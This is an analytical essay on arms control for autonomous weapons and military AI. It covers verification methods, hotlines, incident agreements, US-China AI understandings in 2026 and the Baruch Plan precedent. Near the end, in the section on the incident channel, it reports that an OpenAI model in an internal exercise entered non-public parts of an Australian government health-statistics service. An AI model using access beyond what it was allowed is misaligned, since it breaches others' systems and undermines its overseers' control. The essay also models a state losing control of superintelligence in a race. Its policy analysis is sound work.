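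A majority treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce attacks more than whatever the CCW can agree on, even if most attacks come from states outside the treaty. Suppose those states carry out 85% of autonomous attacks. If members stop completely and stigma leads the others to cut theirs by a tenth, attacks fall by 23.5%. A CCW text that every state accepts would have to cut attacks by more than that to be better, and a text that Russia could have accepted in November 2026 probably would not. But the CCW text would be better if stigma has no effect and the treaty's members would never have used the weapons anyway. This is a real risk, because many of the 98 states are small and at peace. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same problem, since 122 states voted for it but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

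Supporters could make a majority treaty take effect only once certain powers ratify it, so that members would not disarm alone. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has such a condition for 44 named states, and it has never entered into force. A deadline seems more promising. The 98 states could announce now that they will negotiate elsewhere if the CCW produces no binding text by 2028. Russia and the United States would then have to choose between influencing the rules and staying outside them. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials already want states to consider a separate process.

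### What inspections did for chemical and biological weapons

Experience with the chemical and biological weapons treaties suggests that inspections matter. The Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the chemical treaty, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Russian government admitted this only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets.

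The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare their stocks and chemical plants, and an international agency inspects both. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. To protect secrets, members may cover sensitive equipment or limit what inspectors see at a plant, as long as they show in another way that they are complying.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system failed in Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later found that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine is legal to own because waterworks need it, so inspectors could not remove it from the country. Software that recognises vehicles poses a similar problem, because the same program can help a drone deliver medicine or attack a convoy.

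### The transparency problem

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why rivals seldom agree on inspections even when both would save money by disarming. Inspections have to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that they help a rival plan an attack. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman examine this problem among the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

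A small example shows how their condition works. Suppose inspections catch a cheat with probability t. Cheating is worth 4 to a state that gets away with it and costs 6 if it is caught. On average, cheating is then worth

4(1 − t) − 6t = 4 − 10t

so inspections deter it once t reaches 0.4. Suppose the treaty also saves each state 3 in military spending, while inspections expose weaknesses that cost it 5t. A state accepts the treaty only if 5t is at most 3, which means t can be no higher than 0.6. Any inspections between 0.4 and 0.6 will work. If the same inspections expose twice as much, so that they cost 10t, the upper limit drops to 0.3 and no treaty is possible.

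Iraq was right to fear that weapons inspections would expose other secrets. UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons in the 1990s, and American intelligence used their work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Verification was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union, because each could count the other's missile silos and submarines from satellites without learning much about how to destroy them. Their first strategic arms agreements, signed in 1972, limited things that satellites could see.

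Limits on software are hard to verify because the evidence of compliance can itself be a military secret. Inspectors cannot learn enough from the outside of a drone to tell whether it chooses its own targets, but if they read its code to find out, they may also learn which decoys fool it.

### Why the same drone can be legal or illegal

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles but could keep its SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The check worked because the legal and illegal missiles differed physically and both sides trusted the measurement.

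Inspectors have no such measurement for autonomous weapons. A drone that flies at a vehicle its pilot has marked needs a camera, a processor and software that recognises vehicles, and a drone that chooses the vehicle itself can use the same parts. The difference may be a few lines of code that control whether the drone waits for the pilot's mark. A state could change that code before an inspection and change it back the next day.

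A country could also cheat by updating its drones' software at the start of a war, making them all autonomous overnight. Even perfect inspections in peacetime would not prevent this, because the country would be obeying the treaty until the update.

Fujimoto and Benz see no method yet for showing in advance what harm an AI system might do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, but their results are not conclusive enough for experts from rival states to accept as proof. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that AI may change during a negotiation, and that private companies lead its development. The two-year mandate in Geneva gives diplomats little time, but Ukraine's drone makers work on much shorter timescales.

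### Counting weapons and inspecting factories

Counting is the most mature method. Satellites and inspectors have counted missiles, bombers and submarines for decades, and they could also count large uncrewed ships and aircraft. A limit on numbers would reduce the damage if a country later made all its weapons autonomous. But it would not restrict autonomy, and it would be almost impossible to verify for small, mass-produced drones. The politics of arms control have also worsened. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

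Inspectors could examine a few drones from each batch instead of checking every one. If 5% of the drones in a large stockpile have illegal software, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% have it, the chance is 6%. Sampling can therefore detect widespread cheating but would probably miss a small secret unit. Both figures hold only if the state shows its whole stockpile and inspectors recognise illegal software when they see it.

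Factory inspections could check what goes into each weapon. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At a drone factory, inspectors could confirm that a model has no processor able to recognise targets. This would be a strong check because the owner would have to rebuild the drone to cheat. But a treaty that allows drones to follow a marked target through jamming must also allow the processor. Many small workshops can also add a guidance module after the drone leaves the factory, and inspectors would never visit most of these workshops.

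### Logs of human approval

A treaty could require a record of who approved each attack. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013. It might work as follows:

1. When an operator approves an attack, the control station stores the video, the time and the operator's identity.
2. A program computes a hash of that record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the video.
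3. The state sends its hashes to a treaty agency each day and keeps the records secret.
4. If an attack later looks suspicious, the state shows the agency the record for that attack. The agency recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it already has.

The method fits Coe and Vaynman's condition unusually well, because the state reveals one old record and nothing about the rest of its forces. A rival could infer from the number of hashes how busy an army is, but the state can prevent this by sending the same number every day, using dummy records to make up the difference.

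Logs reveal later changes to a record, and a missing log is suspicious if the agency can show whose drone made the attack. But logs do not show whether the operator thought about the decision. A soldier who spends 20 seconds on each name leaves a perfect log, as does a program that presses the button under a soldier's identity. A state could also keep some drones outside the system and deny owning them. The cryptography is old and reliable, and websites have used public logs of this kind for years to expose forged security certificates. The military use is immature, since no armed force has agreed to send its hashes to an outsider.

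### Monitoring computing power

The most detailed recent work on verification concerns data centres. In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how a state uses thousands of advanced chips. They include security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips' connections, and protection for whistleblowers. These methods are largely independent, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat. Baker and colleagues add that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against serious attacks.

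Such monitoring could detect a secret attempt to train a frontier model, but it would be useless for most drones. Training a program to recognise vehicles might take about 10²⁰ calculations, which one advanced chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would finish in about three days. A frontier model that needs 10²⁶ calculations would take the same chip almost 8,000 years, so its developer needs a large data centre that others can find. A treaty on autonomous weapons therefore cannot rely on this method, although an agreement to limit the most advanced AI could.

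### Cryptographic proofs

A drone could also prove which program it is running without revealing the program. In the simplest version, called attestation, inspectors approve a program and record its hash. A protected chip in the drone later computes the hash of the software the drone has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the software. Phones and servers already use this technique.

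Checking a drone's software by having its processor sign a hash of the program is vulnerable to tampering, because the state being checked owns the drone and can take it apart. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD server processors, with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government could spend far more, and with the drone's key it could run any program and still sign the hash of the approved one.

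Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics, rather than a protected chip, to show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested a physical version in 2014 for confirming that a nuclear warhead is real without learning its design. For AI, the proofs are slow to produce. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported that it could prove the output of one image-recognition network on a small picture in about two seconds. At that rate, proving the outputs for a drone camera that takes 30 pictures a second would take a minute for each second of flight. Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a few pictures after the flight, but this may be impossible if the drone has exploded.

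Both techniques identify a program but do not show what it would do. Inspectors would first have to examine the approved program closely enough to know that it always waits for a pilot, which brings back the problem of secrets. One way to avoid this is to enforce the rule with a small separate component that blocks the weapon until it receives a signed approval from a person. Inspectors could examine all of that component without seeing the targeting software. If the person signed the approval before launch, jamming could not block it, but the person could not take account of a civilian who walked up later. The state could still remove the component in wartime, so its drones would have to be built to make removal slow.

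### Rules that fit the available checks

None of these methods could verify a ban on having autonomous weapons, at least for small drones. Rules on using them are easier to check because attacks leave evidence. Ukrainian and Russian engineers already take apart each other's captured drones, and an intact memory chip can show whether the software was able to choose a target by itself. Wreckage, video and approval logs could together make a strong case that a particular attack broke the rules. This evidence comes after people have died, so it can deter violations only if violators expect to be punished.

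A ban on autonomous attacks on people would probably be a better first step than a ban on autonomy in general. It would leave missile defence and most anti-tank weapons legal, so major powers would give up less and gain less by cheating. States would still dispute whether it covered drones that attack a truck and kill its driver. The states that want a treaty could test verification methods before 2028 without Russian or American consent. Austria and Brazil, for example, could fit approval logs to some of their own drones, let each other's inspectors try to defeat the logs, and present the results in Geneva.

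## Agreements and communication channels between rivals

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their drone software soon. They can still agree on confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, which do not limit weapons. A government can use a hotline to correct a misreading, for example by telling a rival that the drones gathering near its coast are there to train. A leader who expects an answer within the hour also has a reason to wait before acting. But a hotline will not stop a government that has decided to attack, or solve a commitment problem, in which a declining state fears what a stronger rival will do later.

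### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders could choose their words carefully and translators could translate them accurately. Operators sent test messages every hour.

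The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could have taken these for an American attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin told the Egyptians.

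Kosygin had some reason to believe Johnson, because an attack by the aircraft would have immediately exposed a lie. Suppose an uncrewed American boat rams a Chinese patrol ship, and Chinese officers think there is a 30% chance that the Americans meant it. Washington then sends a message blaming a software fault. If it would send that message after 90% of accidents but also after 60% of deliberate attacks, the chance that the ramming was deliberate falls only to 22%. Suppose instead that Washington must also order its other boats back to port, and that it would do both after 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks. The chance then falls to about 5%.

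In that second case, hearing nothing would raise the chance of a deliberate attack to 79%, so it matters whether anyone uses the line. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Chinese officials often refuse calls, Washington can learn very little from their silence, and the line is of little use in a crisis.

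A hotline also cannot settle a real dispute. President Carter used the US-Soviet hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. If two automated systems exchanged fire within seconds, a message between capitals would arrive too late to stop them, though it could still help leaders prevent the next exchange.

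### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other by steering across each other's paths and aiming their guns. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. In 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbade their ships to simulate attacks on each other and required them to signal their manoeuvres and give several days' notice of dangerous activities. It also set up a yearly meeting where officers reviewed complaints.

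By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. In October 1973, during another Middle East war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without a known clash. Relations had improved by 1972, which probably explains part of the fall in incidents. But the yearly meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again, which suggests the navies found the agreement useful in itself.

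The agreement worked because neither navy gained much from a collision. It did not stop a government that wanted to make a point. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to sail through Soviet waters.

China and the United States adopted similar rules for ships and aircraft in 2014. The Pentagon nevertheless counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China objects to the American patrols themselves, so a rule that makes them safer appeals less to Beijing than the 1972 rules did to Moscow.

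### The warning centre that never opened

In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the notice had not reached the operators. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would together compare launch data from both countries' warning systems. An officer who saw an alarm from one country's system could have checked it against the other's data.

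The idea was practical, since Russian officers had already done much the same in Colorado for about three weeks around New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. The permanent centre stalled over who would pay Russian taxes on American equipment and who would be liable for damage during construction. Lawyers could have solved both problems if the presidents had pressed them to, but disputes over missile defence, and then over much else, left neither side keen to push for a solution. Attempts to revive the project later in the decade also failed.

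Simpler channels between the United States and Russia have survived. Since 1988 the two countries have notified each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and each runs its own end of the link. In November 2024, when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, it warned Washington through this system about 30 minutes beforehand, although the agreement did not require it to. The warning lowered the risk that Americans would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it did not protect Ukrainians from the missile.

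The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is easier to set up than the Moscow centre, but also easier to neglect, because, like these notifications, it does not require either country to build anything on the other's soil.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. The presidents also agreed that armed forces should develop AI prudently, but didn't say what that would require.

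In September 2026, under President Trump, the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Their diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with a further exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House also announced the dialogue and the channel.

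The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian report that relies on the South China Morning Post. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state account of the leaders' next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, does not mention a memorandum.

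The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting comes from an interview. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent has generally described more than Chinese officials have published:

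| Meeting | Chinese government's account | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents | Each side would swiftly report serious incidents with its models; the US also expected to discuss checks before release and human authority over consequential decisions |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi said the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control | Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved |

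Bessent's account of the conversation may well be correct. Xi's published remark is compatible with it, and the Lima statement shows that China will accept such language. But Chinese officers receive their orders from Beijing, and the published Chinese text gives them no rule about military operations. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

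### What the Shenzhen understanding leaves open

Bessent described the understanding in three ways within one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

These rules differ a great deal. A rule covering every military decision would forbid using a Phalanx gun in automatic mode against a missile, which neither navy would accept. A rule covering only the launch of major operations would allow nearly everything. Once a general had ordered an attack on an island, a thousand drones could be left to choose their own targets for a week. A rule covering major actions might forbid that, depending on whether the week's fighting counts as one action or thousands of small ones.

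Nobody has published a definition of "major" either. It could refer to the number of weapons, the number of people at risk or the chance of escalation. Using a single drone to sink a rival's patrol boat would be a small operation, but it could still start a large war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent mentioned no way to verify compliance, and an outsider who sees an attack begin cannot tell whether a person ordered it.

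The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says the leaders chose that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry writes "AI". The difference matters because if the understanding covers only very advanced systems, it leaves out the cheap software that steers most drones.

The incident channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents qualify or what should follow an alert. It also reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials might have suspected American spies. An early warning from Washington would have helped, but actual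 spies would also blame a runaway model. American officials could make the warning more believable by handing over the model's activity logs, and the two governments could decide now what such logs should contain.

It also matters whether the officials who answer can explain military actions. The Treasury leads the American side of the trade talks, where the AI dialogue began, but a Treasury official cannot tell China why an American drone swarm has turned towards Hainan. The military memorandum would fill this gap if the two sides finish it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could name the office responsible on each side and have the two offices exchange test messages, as the hotline's operators did.

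Analysts expect modest progress at best. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it hard for them to act together (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The Beijing analyst Wang Zichen was more hopeful, saying that working-level and military contacts could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

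### Pledges on nuclear launch

Governments' promises to keep people in control of nuclear use differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to cover warning systems. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, so their promise does not cover faulty warning software.

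No one can inspect a nuclear command system to check that a government is keeping its pledge to leave launch decisions to humans. The pledges are still fairly believable, because leaders have a strong reason of their own not to hand those decisions to a machine. For the same reason, the pledges may change little. They would matter most for a government that is tempted to automate retaliation because it fears losing its leadership in a first strike.

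A pledge can also gain force when a country writes it into its own law. Congress made human control over nuclear use American policy in the defence act for fiscal 2025, so an official who wanted to automate part of the process would have to explain how that complied with the policy.

### Declarations on responsible use

The United States launched the nonbinding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI throughout its life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that commitment before other states joined in November 2023.

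The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits the same year, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Support from the largest military powers has shrunk since then:

| Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
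| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 at the summit | No | No | No |

The Seoul blueprint was more specific than the text from The Hague and restored the language on nuclear weapons, which may be why China dropped out. The American refusal to sign in A Coruña fits the administration's general dislike of international rules on AI, but Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed.

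These declarations therefore do little to prevent a war between the great powers. They may do more among allies. A small NATO member without its own experts can copy the testing rules into its procedures, and armed forces that fight together benefit from testing in similar ways. That could prevent accidents even if Russia ignores the declarations.

### Measures designed for AI

In a 2021 report for the think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed several confidence-building measures for military AI, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

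Navies could mark autonomous vehicles with a distinctive light or radio signal. A captain who meets a marked boat would know that nobody aboard can answer a radio call, that the boat may react oddly to a close pass, and that sinking it would kill no one. The absence of deaths can help contain a crisis. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an attack on Iran and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. But a mark may invite harassment, and marking is mostly a peacetime measure because a navy at war would switch the signal off.

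Under rules agreed in 1986, East and West had to give 42 days' notice of large military exercises in Europe and admit observers to the largest. States learned to avoid these duties by declaring numbers just below the thresholds. For its Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia declared 12,700 troops, when later rules required it to invite observers at 13,000. Many Western officials thought the true number was far higher. A threshold for drones would be even easier to avoid, since an army could quickly divide 10,000 drones among ten exercises. But a state's refusal to explain its military activity can still serve as a warning. In February 2022, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its troops near the border, and Russia did not answer.

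Rivals could also keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, such as the waters where the other side's missile submarines patrol. A ban on all uncrewed boats in a zone would be much easier to check than a ban on only autonomous ones, because a rival can see a boat but not its software. However, the broader ban would also keep out harmless survey craft. Underwater vehicles threaten submarines most, but they would be harder to detect than surface boats.

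Sharing accident reports would help when both sides' systems have the same faults. If American engineers found that fog makes an image recogniser mistake fishing boats for warships, the United States would be somewhat safer if it told China, because a Chinese drone that made the same mistake could hit an American ally or start a crisis. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1962, when officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks they were fitting to some warheads, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit them too. However, an enemy could also use a report on fog to choose when to attack. Governments are more likely to disclose faults they have already repaired, and faults in navigation or collision avoidance rather than in targeting.

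Agreed test standards reveal less, because each country could run the tests privately. The two countries' shared list could cover how a drone behaves when it loses contact or when another drone flies straight at it. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could get in the way. A shared standard would give engineers in both countries an argument for running the tests, but it would not prove that anyone had run them.

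### When an unchecked promise changes behaviour

An agreement that nobody can verify works best when neither side would gain by breaking it. If two ships agree to pass on the right, a captain who secretly plans to pass on the left only risks a collision. Much of the 1972 agreement was of this kind, as are rules on how autonomous boats should give way to each other.

Promises to hold back from arming are harder to believe, even between states that both prefer restraint. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it arms alone, and 2 if both arm. A state that has decided to arm therefore gains if its rival holds back, so it will promise restraint as readily as an honest state would, and its promise gives the rival no information. The mathematician Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Promises are even weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, because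 a state does better by arming even if it believes its rival will hold back.

By this standard, the Shenzhen understanding has some value where autonomy would frighten both governments anyway, as with a machine that could start a war by itself, but little where autonomy helps win battles. An army whose drones lose contact with their pilots will be tempted to let the drones choose targets, regardless of what its president told a rival leader.

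Officials within a government can disagree, however, and a public promise can affect what they decide. An officer who wants a person to approve each strike can cite the promise to a colleague who wants to act faster. Lawyers can write it into a manual, and trainers can then teach it to thousands of people who do not think about the rivalry with China. The promise must be published and exactly worded to have these effects, and the military part of the Shenzhen understanding is neither. A state that breaks its promise also cannot be certain of hiding it, because evidence may surface later from wreckage, a defector or a leaked order.

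### Do such measures legitimise the weapons?

Campaigners for a treaty object that codes of "responsible" use make autonomous weapons respectable. A defence minister who has endorsed such a code can buy the weapons and present the purchase as cautious. Governments that oppose a ban can also offer the code as a substitute, much as American officials in Geneva have preferred voluntary norms to binding rules.

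Chinese officials have raised a different worry about hotlines and incident rules, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. If rules halve the chance of a dangerous encounter per patrol but the United States then sends twice as many patrols, the expected number of dangerous encounters stays the same. The concern is reasonable, though refusing calls also raises the risk for Chinese crews.

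The weight of these objections depends on what a measure would replace. Washington and Moscow still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons nine years after they set up the hotline, and it is hard to argue that the hotline made those weapons more acceptable. The same applies to rules on how autonomous boats pass each other, because both navies will have the boats anyway. Broad declarations on responsible use are easier to offer in place of a treaty. Governments that want both a declaration and a treaty could say so in the declaration, just as a state can sign an incident agreement and still vote for a ban. So far, the United States and China have not accepted a ban, so denying them a working telephone line would not remove any weapons.

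## Shared development and jointly agreed limits

A hotline makes a rivalry less dangerous but leaves the rivals competing. More ambitious proposals would change the competition by having rivals develop advanced AI together or agree on how far any of them may take it. Most of these proposals concern frontier models and superintelligence, not drones. The closest precedent is the 1946 attempt to put nuclear technology under international control.

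### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, because the committee thought inspectors could not reliably control states that ran these activities themselves. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would have them all if the scheme collapsed and each state seized the plants on its soil.

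President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan at the UN that June. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe his changes to the committee's version. Baruch left mining to private companies, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The committee had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International control*.

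The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would first have to let outsiders survey its uranium and other resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The United States could therefore learn Soviet secrets, then withdraw and keep its bombs, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

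Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 5 from a completed agreement and lose 3 if it revealed its resources and the Americans then quit. It would benefit on average from going first only if the Americans had more than a 3/8 chance of finishing. The United States faced the same kind of gamble under the sequence Gromyko proposed. Smaller, matched steps would have reduced what each side risked at any point, but a state cannot take back information once it has revealed it.

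A better order would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it away. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission backed the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto kept the Security Council from adopting it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

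A similar problem could arise with AI if Washington asked Beijing to open its data centres before American companies accepted any limits. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because its strategic value has no obvious ceiling. A larger nuclear arsenal adds little security once a state can retaliate after any attack, but a state may always see a reason to keep developing AI.

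### What the nuclear agency offered instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, attempted much less. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the agency's work as "partial measures". The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and in return checks that they do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own the world's nuclear plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the agency's inspections compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons.

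Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty help explain this, but some countries also never built the weapons because they had alliances with nuclear powers. The inspections, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until 1991, after which the agency sought wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

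The equivalent bargain for AI would offer countries advanced chips or access to frontier models in exchange for accepting inspections. This could appeal to a country that has neither. It would appeal much less to the United States and China, which already have their own models and whose competition matters most for the risk of a great-power war.

### Four designs for AI

The proposals for AI differ in how much control governments would have to share.

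| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | What a defector gains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint international project | A board of member states | Members, by banning rival projects at home | A copy of the shared model and a head start | Theft, deadlock or seizure by a host country |
| Licensing agency | The agency's board | National regulators and chip suppliers | Faster progress than licensed rivals | Secret or exempt military projects |
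| Coalition that pools development | Its members | Members, by withholding chips and models | Freedom from the coalition's safety rules | Excluded rivals speed up |
| Conditional halt | The governments that sign | The signatories, through sanctions or by resuming work | A lead while the others wait | A holdout, or undetected cheating |

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have been the only body to run dangerous nuclear plants. But a spy can copy a trained model onto a few drives, while a state that wanted the authority's uranium would have had to seize a plant. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control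 of superintelligence.

In the same year, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an agency like the IAEA to inspect the most capable AI projects and test whether they meet safety standards. Such an agency would need a rule for military work. The nuclear inspection system lets a state withdraw material from inspection to use it in submarine reactors, and a similar exemption for AI could cover the systems that rivals fear most.

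Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", calls for a coalition whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and act together to keep outsiders from undercutting them, for instance through controls on chips. A few friendly states could start quickly, without waiting for Russia or China. But Chinese leaders could reasonably see an American-led coalition that controls chips as an attempt to hold China back, and respond by competing harder.

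A conditional halt would take effect only after certain rivals had joined, like the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, so a government could promise restraint without the danger of being the only one bound by it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, because neither is bound. If both sign and comply, each gets 3 instead of 2. Once the treaty is in force, however, a state could still get 4 by secretly breaking it. The condition also gives every required member a veto, which has kept the test ban from entering into force. A halt that required only the few states able to build such AI would be easier to start, though others might catch up later.

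### When self-interest favours a halt

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would stop work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Two states each choose to race or pause, and one may have a lead over the other. The state with the higher score usually wins. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI and causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses and wins causes no catastrophe. If the two states are equally capable and uncertainty about the technology is low, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

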